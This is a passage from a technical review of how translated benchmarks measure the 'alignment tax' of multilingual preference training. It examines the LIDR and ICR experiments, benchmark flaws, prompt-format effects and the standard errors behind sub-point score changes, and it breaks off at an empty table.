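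The translated benchmarks don't cover every language, and some have fewer questions than the English originals. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, trained models on preferences in ten languages but could test ARC in only eight, because there was no version in Korean or Japanese. Judging by the standard errors that Yang and colleagues report, Spanish TruthfulQA has about 790 questions instead of 817, and Spanish HellaSwag has between 9,000 and 9,500 instead of 10,042. The missing questions make it slightly misleading to compare a model's English score with its Spanish score, but they don't affect a comparison of two models in Spanish, since both answer the same questions.

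Two later versions of MMLU rely more on people to translate or check the text. For OpenAI's MMMLU, professionals translated the test into 14 languages. Global MMLU, by Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), covers 42 languages with a mixture of professional translations, machine translations corrected by volunteers and paid annotators, and uncorrected machine translations. So a Global MMLU score may be based on human-checked text in one language and unchecked text in another.

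Global MMLU also marks which questions depend on a particular culture. Singh and colleagues had people label a sample of MMLU and found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Even a perfect translation into Hindi would keep this regional focus. Using the labels, researchers can check whether a model's score changes on the culturally sensitive questions, the others, or both.

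### How much the translations distort the scores

For widely spoken languages, ChatGPT's translations of MMLU seem good enough to give about the same scores as professional ones. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested 15 fine-tuned models on both Okapi's ChatGPT translation and the professionally translated MMMLU. In Spanish, every model scored slightly higher on ChatGPT's translation, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. In Chinese, the difference was less than a point in either direction. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both versions.

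These results cover only MMLU, in two languages with plenty of text on which ChatGPT could have trained. They are weak evidence for languages like Bengali or Swahili, where translation mistakes are probably more common. HellaSwag may also be harder to translate than MMLU, because its wrong endings are supposed to be odd, and a translator that smooths them out can change how easy the question is.

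Even a good translation of an English test leaves out things that speakers of the other language know but the original doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on instructions that were either written by native speakers or machine-translated from English. They then compared the models on the translated MMLU and on CMMLU, a similar test with questions from Chinese sources.

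| Model and training data | CMMLU | MMLU translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, native instructions | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, translated by Cohere's model | 68.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, translated by Google | 67.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, native instructions | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, translated by Cohere's model | 76.2 | 57.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, translated by Google | 75.8 | 58.0 |

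For the smaller model, the choice of training data changed the score by 4 to 5 points on CMMLU, the Chinese test, but by about 1 point or less on translated MMLU. Translated MMLU alone would therefore have shown little of this difference. For the larger model, however, the gap was bigger on translated MMLU than on CMMLU. The CMMLU gap nearly disappeared in both models when Chen and colleagues trained with a learning rate 100 times lower, which makes each update much smaller.

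A broader study, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared benchmark scores with the judgments of human users. Scores on tests made for the local language had a correlation of 0.68 with local users' judgments, compared with 0.47 for translated tests, which is another reason to prefer local tests. This suggests that translated tests could miss an alignment tax, because a model could keep its scores on them while becoming less useful to people who speak the language.

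### Mistakes in the original questions

Translation preserves the mistakes in the English tests. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. The errors are concentrated in certain subjects, including virology, where 57% of the checked questions had one. If the English key marks the wrong option as correct, so does the Spanish one, and a model that chooses the right answer loses the point in both languages.

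HellaSwag has a more basic problem. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found ungrammatical texts, typing errors, misleading prompts and questions with several equally good endings. When they showed models only the endings, without the beginning of each text, more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. A test of common sense should require the beginning, because which ending makes sense depends on what happened before it.

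Much of a HellaSwag score thus seems to reflect how well a model recognizes which ending looks like ordinary text. If preference training left that ability intact, it could damage the model's grasp of everyday events and hardly change the score. The researchers concluded that nobody should use HellaSwag in its present form, and released a corrected subset called GoldenSwag.

### One model with two ARC scores

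Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the starting model for LIDR, averages 42.3% on translated ARC Challenge in the paper by Yang and colleagues. Li and colleagues report 72.2% for the same model and benchmark. Differences in the languages, the number of solved examples and the format could explain the 30-point gap, though neither paper states whether the model saw the answer options together.

The choice of languages cannot explain why Li and colleagues' average is higher. Yang and colleagues averaged over English, Spanish, Russian, German, French and Chinese. Li and colleagues dropped Russian and added Italian, Portuguese and Arabic. If scores on the five shared languages had been the same in both papers, the average on the three new ones would have had to be about 121% to bring the overall average up to 72.2%. The highest score in Yang and colleagues' paper, for English, was 53.2%.

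The number of examples in the prompt probably explains little. Yang and colleagues used none, and Li and colleagues used five. In *Models Know Models Best*, the somewhat smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 73.7% on English ARC Challenge with no examples and 74.8% with five when the prompt listed all the options. The 1-billion-parameter base model scored 35.5% with no examples and 37.3% with five when each option was scored separately.

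Changing the format has a much larger effect. Borchmann scored the same models both ways:

| Model | Options scored separately | Options shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 47.3 | 86.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2 | 91.3 |

The most likely explanation is therefore that Yang and colleagues scored the options separately, while Li and colleagues showed the model all of them together. The harness's built-in task for the Okapi version of ARC also scores options separately. Li and colleagues' set-up was not easier in general, since they measured 48.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Global MMLU over ten languages, while Yang and colleagues measured 56.7% on the Okapi version of MMLU over six.

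The same confusion has affected comparisons between models. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of more than 35 points. Borchmann's measurements suggest that Meta changed the format in between. In a fixed format, the gain was about 7 points when the options were scored separately and 12 when they were presented together. Format can even reverse a ranking. Qwen 14B scored lower than Mistral 7B with the options separate and higher with them together. *OLMES* rightly calls an ARC Challenge score generally uninterpretable without such details.

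Showing the options together is not always better. In *Models Know Models Best*, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model scored between 25.1% and 25.7% on HellaSwag with lettered options, about what guessing would give, however many examples it received. The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model rose from 34.5% with no examples to 57.8% with five. Borchmann generally recommends showing the options but makes an exception for HellaSwag, because its task is to continue a text, which language models do anyway.

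Other papers choose the format differently. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) scores the options separately on the Okapi versions of ARC and HellaSwag because this gives a more reliable signal early in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* tests each model in both formats and keeps the better result. That is reasonable for ranking finished models but would be risky for measuring a loss of ability from alignment. If the starting model did better in one format and the trained model in the other, part of the difference between their scores would come from the format.

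### When shared flaws cancel

The best defense of these benchmarks is that inaccurate scores can still measure an alignment tax, as long as the difference between them is accurate. If a model answers the same flawed questions in the same format before and after training, the flaws may affect both scores equally and cancel out when we subtract one from the other. For example, a wrong answer key that lowers both scores by a point has no effect on the tax. Yang and colleagues' 42% and Li and colleagues' 72% could therefore both be valid baselines within their own experiments.

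The defense works for many flaws, but it exaggerates how much cancels. Suppose that a share $f$ of the questions is so flawed that the score on them has nothing to do with ability. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on the sound questions and $c$ its accuracy on the flawed ones, then its score is

$$S=(1-f)\,A+f\,c$$

If $c$ stays the same during training, it cancels in the difference, but the factor $(1-f)$ remains:

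$$S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}=(1-f)\,(A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}})$$

With 6.49% of MMLU questions faulty, a true loss of 2 points would appear as 1.87, which is close enough. For ARC with separate scoring, if we count the 31% of questions that need a comparison as useless, which probably overstates the problem, the same loss would appear as 1.38. Flaws that cancel in this way make a loss look smaller and harder to detect, but they cannot turn it into a gain.

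A more serious problem arises when training changes $c$, meaning how the model handles the flaw. Format is the clearest case. *Models Know Models Best* reports that, with five examples and lettered options, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 34.4% on ARC Challenge as a base model and 53.9% after Meta's instruction tuning. The model probably learned to answer with the right letter, since instruction tuning seems unlikely to have taught it that much school science. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the small gains in their own experiment came from better instruction following, which helped the model use the five examples. If training adds 3 points in this way and destroys knowledge worth 2 points, the researchers see a gain of 1 point and report no tax.

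Translated text can cause the same problem. LIDR's preferred responses outside English are translations, so the training makes translated text more probable, and the test questions and options are also translations. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on translated data raises scores on translated tests. Yang and colleagues argued that this risk was small because a language model had translated their training data, while machine translation had produced the benchmarks. But ChatGPT, which is also a language model, translated the benchmarks, so the two kinds of text may be more alike than they assumed. The effect would not necessarily raise the scores, since it could make the true and false options more probable to the same degree. We can't tell which happened from the total scores alone.

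Subtraction also doesn't help with knowledge that the tests leave out. If training reduced a model's knowledge of how Spanish courts work, its score on a translated MMLU that covers American courts would not change.

Researchers could check for some of these problems with little extra work. They could test the starting model and the trained model on ARC twice, first scoring each option separately and then showing all the options together. A loss of science knowledge should lower both scores, while a change in how the model handles lettered options should affect only the second. To check for translation problems, they could compare the models on a test that native speakers wrote, such as CMMLU, as well as on the translated MMLU.

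## Two experiments that reported no alignment tax

Wen Yang and the same four colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran both the LIDR and ICR experiments. LIDR came out in October 2024, and the team revised it the following February for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. ICR followed in March 2025 and appeared at another conference, ACL, that July. Each time, the team trained a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preferences in five languages, ran the four translated benchmarks before and after, and concluded that the training had no alignment tax. ICR is not an independent check on LIDR, since the team used the same translations, the same testing program and the same kind of loss.

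### How LIDR turns English answers into preferred responses

LIDR relies on the fact that many models answer better in English than in other languages. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 instructions on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 9.60 in English, 8.34 in Spanish, 4.69 in German and 2.21 in Russian. The Russian score was low partly because the model often replied in the wrong language.

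For the question about why ice floats, the method builds preference pairs in four steps:

1. The model answers the English and the Spanish version of the question separately.
2. It translates its English answer into Spanish.
3. For the Spanish question, the translated answer becomes the preferred response, and the answer that the model wrote directly in Spanish becomes the rejected one.
4. For the English question, the original English answer is the preferred response. The rejected one is an answer that the model wrote in another language, chosen at random, and then translated into English.

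This only makes sense if the English answers remain better after translation, and on average they did. GPT-4 scored the translated answers 9.32 in Spanish and 7.75 in Russian, well above the answers the model had written directly in those languages. The individual pairs are less reliable. When GPT-4 compared the two responses in 100 pairs per language, the supposedly better one won 74% of the time in Russian but only 57% in Spanish. Many of the Spanish pairs therefore trained the model to favor a response that GPT-4 did not prefer.

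The way LIDR builds its pairs gives some reason to expect a small alignment tax. The model wrote all the responses itself, so the training does not push it toward unfamiliar text. The Russian pairs probably teach it mainly to reply in Russian, which should not require much change to what it knows about chemistry or history.

### The added likelihood term

LIDR adds a second term to the DPO loss:

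$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. This term is the usual SFT loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens, so it falls only when that response becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

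Yang and colleagues took the term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The probability of the correct solutions fell during training with ordinary DPO but rose when the term was added. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the term and 61.8% without it.

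In the example about ice, the DPO loss was 0.626 both when the probability of the density answer rose to 0.020 and when it fell to 0.005. If that answer has ten tokens, the added term is 0.391 in the first case and 0.530 in the second, which brings the total loss to 1.017 and 1.156. Training therefore favors making the density answer more likely.

### LIDR's training and benchmark scores

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 English instructions from the Alpagasus dataset and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish, Russian, German and French. They trained for two rounds, each a single pass through the data, with a learning rate of 5e-7 and batches of 16 pairs. With one pair per instruction and language, each round had only about 310 updates. For round two, the round-one model wrote and translated new responses. It also replaced Llama-3-8B-Instruct as DPO's reference model, so the second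 round penalized drift from the round-one model.

The benchmark scores below are averages over the five training languages and Chinese, which Yang and colleagues left out of the training to see whether its effects would spread to other languages. Scores are percentages, and the ± values are standard errors, which indicate how much a score could vary by chance.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | After round one | After round two | Total change |
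|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.66 ± 0.43 | 56.87 ± 0.43 | 56.87 ± 0.43 | +0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 47.24 ± 0.51 | 47.61 ± 0.51 | 47.63 ± 0.51 | +0.39 |
| ARC Challenge | 42.28 ± 1.44 | 43.12 ± 1.44 | 43.21 ± 1.44 | +0.93 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 34.17 ± 1.68 | 34.64 ± 1.69 | 34.72 ± 1.69 | +0.55 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 50.76 ± 1.58 | 51.69 ± 1.57 | 51.65 ± 1.57 | +0.89 |

All five averages rose, and nearly all of the increase came in round one. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC rose in all six languages, including Chinese. The only scores that fell were on MC1 in English, Spanish and German, each by one question.

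Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that is better at non-English languages and rarely replies in the wrong language.

| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Before | After round two | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.87 ± 0.41 | 64.03 ± 0.41 | +0.16 |
| HellaSwag | 51.39 ± 0.52 | 51.30 ± 0.52 | −0.09 |
| ARC Challenge | 43.12 ± 1.44 | 43.38 ± 1.44 | +0.26 |
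| TruthfulQA MC1 | 37.31 ± 1.72 | 37.40 ± 1.72 | +0.09 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 53.95 ± 1.60 | 54.10 ± 1.59 | +0.15 |

(The paper's summary table gives the starting ARC average as 43.21. The six scores by language average 43.12, so two digits probably got swapped.)

Yang and colleagues described these results as slight improvements and concluded that the process "does not incur any alignment tax". The HellaSwag average is a small exception, and the scores by language are more mixed than Llama's. Across MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, nine of the 18 scores rose and nine fell. HellaSwag declined in every language except Russian, though never by more than 0.2 points. The largest decline on the three tests was 0.60 points on Russian ARC, or about seven questions. It would be risky to conclude from the Llama results that LIDR generally improves these scores.

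### How much alignment LIDR bought

Yang and colleagues measured alignment by win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts in several languages, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average win rate over the five training languages rose from 14.72% to 20.86% after round one and 22.18% after round two.

| Win rate | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
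| Before | 24.90 | 18.08 | 7.81 | 8.65 | 14.18 |
| After round one | 30.11 | 21.82 | 18.01 | 16.87 | 17.51 |
| After round two | 34.09 | 21.21 | 19.25 | 16.02 | 20.34 |

The win rate more than doubled in Russian, where the model had often replied in the wrong language, but rose by only about 3 points in Spanish. Qwen2's average win rate rose from 16.01% to 21.85%. So the training did have an effect, even though the benchmark scores stayed steady.

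The second round may have added less than the win rates suggest, because AI judges tend to prefer longer responses. The later ICR paper includes LIDR's length-controlled win rates, which use a statistical model to remove the influence of length. By that measure, Llama's average rose from 13.74% to 17.59% in round one, then fell to 16.79% in round two.

### How ICR takes a reward from an English-aligned model

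LIDR assumes that the translated English answer is always the better one. With ICR, Yang and colleagues instead scored several responses in the same language and let the scores decide. The scores come from the reward equation behind DPO, without its $Z(x)$ term. Yang and colleagues applied it to a model trained with DPO in English and the SFT model that it started from, and added a penalty for length:

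$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}-\lambda\,|y|$$

- $y$ is a response in the target language, for instance Spanish.
- $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the English version of the prompt, preceded by a request to answer in the target language.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the response.
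- $\lambda|y|$ is a penalty for length. Yang and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each language so that preferred and rejected responses were about equally long.

Suppose the SFT model gives "Porque el hielo es menos denso que el agua líquida" a probability of 0.010 and the DPO model gives it 0.020. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no length penalty, its reward is 0.069. If the DPO model also halves the probability of "Porque el hielo está frío", that answer's reward is −0.069, and the answer about density becomes the preferred response. English DPO never trained the model on these Spanish sentences, so the method assumes that what the model learned about good answers in English also affects the probabilities it gives to Spanish ones.

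The assumption seems to hold fairly well. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 of the resulting pairs per language, its judgments matched the reward 61% of the time in Spanish and 69% in French, with an average of 66% over five languages, including English. Agreement fell to 59% when the researchers scored each response with the prompt in the response's language instead of English. It fell to 52%, barely above chance, when they translated the responses into English before scoring them.

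For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts into the same four languages. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt in each language. The response with the highest reward became the preferred one, and the one with the lowest reward became the rejected one. The loss, learning rate, batch size and number of rounds were the same as in LIDR, but using three times as many prompts resulted in about 940 updates per round. In round two, the round-one model replaced the DPO model in the reward formula, while the SFT model stayed the same.

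### ICR's benchmark scores and alignment gain

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO. The next table also includes the SFT model it came from. The scores are averages over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| ICR | SFT model | Before ICR (English DPO) | After round two | Change from ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.40 ± 0.43 | 53.49 ± 0.43 | 53.64 ± 0.43 | +0.15 |
| HellaSwag | 49.74 ± 0.51 | 52.31 ± 0.51 | 52.57 ± 0.51 | +0.26 |
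| ARC Challenge | 42.67 ± 1.44 | 46.53 ± 1.45 | 46.74 ± 1.45 | +0.21 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 29.09 ± 1.61 | 34.79 ± 1.69 | 34.92 ± 1.68 | +0.13 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 44.39 ± 1.51 | 50.79 ± 1.61 | 50.92 ± 1.63 | +0.13 |

Yang and colleagues reported "no performance degradation compared to the base model", where "base model" means the model before ICR. This is correct for these averages.

The gains are smaller than those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under LIDR on all five measures. This may be because ICR's preferred responses are not translations, so training on them should do less to raise scores on translated tests. But the two experiments differ in their starting models, prompts and number of languages, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

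ICR's alignment gain was larger than LIDR's. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.71% to 26.43%, and from 11.87% to 26.27% in German. After controlling for length, the average rose from 12.27% to 18.24%, a gain less than half as large. Responses had grown from about 1,700 to about 2,250 characters despite the length penalty.

Yang and colleagues also applied ICR to LIDR's starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and LIDR to ICR's starting model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ICR reached an average win rate of 27.24%, compared with 22.18% for LIDR. They reported only win rates for these runs, not benchmark scores, so readers can't compare how the two methods affected the same model's general abilities.

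### ICR's results by language

The ICR averages combine gains in some languages with losses in others. This table shows the change in points from before ICR to after round two.

| Change | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.63 | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.00 | +0.68 |
| HellaSwag | +0.03 | +0.36 | +0.31 | +0.58 | +0.01 |
| ARC Challenge | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.94 | +0.43 | −0.25 |
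| TruthfulQA MC1 | +0.40 | +1.38 | −0.74 | +0.22 | −0.61 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | +0.89 | −0.38 | +0.14 | +0.42 | −0.44 |

The MMLU row matters most for the question of forgetting. The Spanish score fell from 53.01 to 52.85 and the Russian score from 48.83 to 48.43, and both fell in each of the two rounds. The Russian decline amounts to about 50 fewer correct answers on roughly 13,000 questions. These losses are small, and in return the model's win rate in Russian rose from 13.82% to 25.76%. The declines also don't seem typical of Spanish and Russian, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained slightly on MMLU in both languages under LIDR. Still, the claim that performance did not degrade is true of the average but not of every language.

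The gain in English is uncertain because the paper's detailed table gives the same English score, 0.6295, for both MMLU and HellaSwag after round two. This could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong cell. If there was a copying error, it is more likely to be in the MMLU score. English HellaSwag went from 62.92 to 63.01 and then to 62.95, which looks normal, whereas English MMLU rose by only 0.04 points in round one, from 62.32 to 62.36, and then by 0.59 in round two.

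This English score accounts for most of the average gain on MMLU. If it had stayed at its round-one value of 62.36, the five-language average would have risen by 0.03 points instead of 0.15. The average gain without English is also 0.03, and it comes from French, the only other language that improved. If this score is an error, ICR would still have had little effect on the MMLU average, but most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

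Neither paper gives benchmark scores for a low-resource language. Yang and colleagues trained models with both methods on English together with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, but reported only win rates for these languages. With ICR, the win rate in Thai rose from 14.17% to 29.55%, but in Swahili only from 3.43% to 6.28%. A model with little ability in Swahili might lose some of it more easily than it would lose French, or it might have so little to lose that the tests would hardly detect the loss. We can't tell which from the published results.

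### What the models had already gone through

Both experiments began with models that were already aligned, so they measure only the additional effect of the multilingual stage on general abilities. The LIDR paper gives no scores from before Meta aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the training of ICR's starting model is better documented. Meng, Xia and Chen made it for *SimPO* (2024), a paper that compares methods of preference training. They used a set of English conversations for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO.

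In the ICR results, this English DPO stage looks entirely beneficial. It raised all five averages and the MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC scores in every language. Relative to the SFT model, even Russian MMLU rose slightly overall, from 48.17 to 48.43.

Meng, Xia and Chen tested the two models themselves, in English, and got a less favorable result:

| English scores | SFT model, ICR paper | After DPO, ICR paper | SFT model, *SimPO* | After DPO, *SimPO* |
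|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.52 | 62.32 | 64.88 | 64.31 |
| HellaSwag | 60.08 | 62.92 | 81.37 | 83.87 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.82 | 58.19 | 60.15 | 64.42 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 45.31 | 53.54 | 45.33 | 53.48 |
| GSM8K | not tested | not tested | 46.32 | 38.67 |

The TruthfulQA scores are almost identical in the two papers, which is good evidence that both teams tested the same models. The higher HellaSwag and ARC scores in *SimPO* are not surprising, because Meng, Xia and Chen put 10 and 25 solved examples in the prompt, while Yang and colleagues used none. But both teams used five examples for MMLU, and Yang and colleagues found that English DPO raised the score by 1.80 points, while Meng, Xia and Chen found that it lowered the score by 0.57. Different prompt formats or test versions could explain this, but the papers don't contain enough detail to settle it.

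The two estimates of the effect of English DPO on MMLU differ by 2.37 points. That is more than ten times the change in average MMLU score from the multilingual stage, which was 0.15 points in ICR and 0.21 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in LIDR. If details of the test can change a measured effect by more than 2 points, another team testing the same models before and after ICR might well find a small loss where Yang and colleagues found a small gain.

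The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, fell by 7.65 points after English DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen suggested several possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing, so the drop may not be entirely a loss of mathematical ability. It happened before ICR began, so a comparison that starts from the DPO model doesn't include it.

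## How to read a change of less than one point

In LIDR's main experiment, the average MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 56.66% to 56.87%, and Yang and colleagues reported ±0.43 for both scores. Compared with that margin, the rise of 0.21 points looks like noise, and a fall of the same size would have looked harmless. The argument against an alignment tax requires the changes to be within noise and the noise to be small enough that a serious loss would show. Checking either condition requires the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores, which depends on how many individual answers changed. The ±0.43 describes each score separately, so it doesn't give that uncertainty directly.

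### What the ± values are

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that whole supply. For questions that are simply right or wrong, it is

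$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. Before LIDR, the Llama model answered 53.16% of the 1,172 English ARC questions correctly, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5316\times 0.4684}{1172}}=0.0146$$

The LIDR paper lists this score as 0.5316 ± 0.0146, so its ± values are one standard error. The formula also reproduces the paper's errors for English HellaSwag (0.0049) and English MC1 (0.0168). For English MMLU it gives 0.0040 instead of the printed 0.0038, probably because the testing program calculates the error within each of the 57 subjects and then combines them.

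Neither paper's benchmark tables define the symbol, and a reader could easily mistake the standard error for a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For English ARC, the 95% interval runs from 50.3% to 56.0%. A range of one standard error on each side runs from 51.7% to 54.6%, and a range of that kind misses the true score about a third of the time. Under the author checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors may use error bars of one standard error but should state that they are doing so.

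These intervals use a normal approximation, which assumes that possible scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that the approximation makes error bars too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other intervals for small tests, such as the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, but agree that the usual formula works with thousands of questions. TruthfulQA, the smallest test here, has about 800, so the approximation should be good enough for whole benchmarks. It is less reliable for single MMLU subjects, which average about 250 questions.

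### The error of an average over languages

The ± beside each average in the LIDR paper is the mean of the errors for the six languages. On MMLU these range from 0.0038 to 0.0044, and their mean is 0.0043. But an average over several tests is usually more precise than any one of them, because a lucky set of questions in one language can offset an unlucky set in another. If the six tests had nothing to do with each other, the error of the average would be

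$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2+\dots+\mathrm{SE}_6^2}=0.0017$$

That would be too optimistic, because the six tests are translations of the same questions. If MMLU contains many chemistry questions that the model tends to get wrong, they lower its score in Spanish, Russian and German alike, and averaging the scores doesn't remove the effect. The printed 0.0043, or 0.43 points, is correct only if luck affects all six languages in exactly the same way. The true value must lie between 0.17 and 0.43 points.

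Statisticians call a group of related questions a cluster. For clusters of equal size $m$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 points when he allowed for the clusters. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. If the same value held for six translations of MMLU, the error of LIDR's average would be about 0.27 points. This is only a rough guide, because MGSM tests a different ability and Miller used different models.

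Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a collection in which many problems share a template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and in the second case it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Counting LIDR's roughly 80,000 MMLU answers as 80,000 separate questions would be the same mistake, though probably a milder one.

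### If the two scores came from separate tests

With only published totals, the simplest way to judge a change is to treat the scores before and after training as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions. The error of the difference is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{before}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}$$

For MMLU, the error of the difference is about 0.61 points, larger than the error of either score. A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its error in either direction. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true difference must be about 2.80 times the error, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. The table applies this calculation to the averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the printed errors. All figures are in percentage points except those in the second-to-last column.

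| LIDR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Change | Error of the difference | Change in standard errors | Smallest loss detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.21 | 0.61 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | +0.39 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| ARC Challenge | +0.93 | 2.04 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | +0.55 | 2.38 | 0.2 | 6.7 |

None of the changes is close to statistically significant. Even the largest change in a single language, a rise of 2.05 points on German ARC, is about one standard error. By this measure, the "slight improvement" that Yang and colleagues reported can't be distinguished from no change.

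The last column gives more reason to doubt the claim that alignment did not reduce the model's general abilities. We could be fairly sure of detecting a loss on ARC only if the model's average score fell from 42.3% to about 36.6%. Guessing gives about 25%, so a drop that large would remove a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation above overstates the uncertainty, because the two models answered the same questions. After 620 small updates, a model will usually still get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. If the test has unusually easy questions, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. A paired comparison accounts for this by going question by question and counting only the answers that changed.

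Suppose that, on a benchmark of $n$ questions, $b$ answers went from right to wrong after training and $c$ went from wrong to right. The score changes by $(c-b)/n$. If training had no real effect on ability, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test (1947) calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

On English ARC, the Llama model had 623 correct answers before LIDR and 628 after, but we can't tell from these totals how many individual answers changed. If 23 did, or 2% of the test, then 14 must have gone from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 14 of the 23 would be improvements about 20% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the model had improved. If only five answers had changed, all from wrong to right, the corresponding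 probability would be about 3%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test to find out whether techniques for running models more cheaply make them less accurate. When there is no true loss, they showed, the error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong. In one experiment, they ran part of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's calculations at lower numerical precision, and its accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. If we treat the two runs as separate tests, the error of the difference is about 0.44 points and the fall isn't significant. With the paired comparison, the error was 0.19 points, and a fair coin would produce so lopsided a result only about once in 60,000 attempts. They also found a significant loss of just 0.29 points in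 a larger model.

If 2% of LIDR's roughly 13,000 MMLU answers changed, the standard error of the difference would be 0.12 points instead of 0.61. The rise of 0.21 points would then be 1.7 standard errors, which is still not significant but no longer negligible. The 2% is an assumption, because Yang and colleagues published only total scores. The next table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. It treats LIDR's six-language average as a single test of 13,000 questions, and includes the largest fall on MMLU in the ICR experiment, 0.40 points in Russian.

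| Share of answers that changed | Error of the difference, in points | LIDR average, +0.21, in standard errors | ICR Russian, −0.40, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
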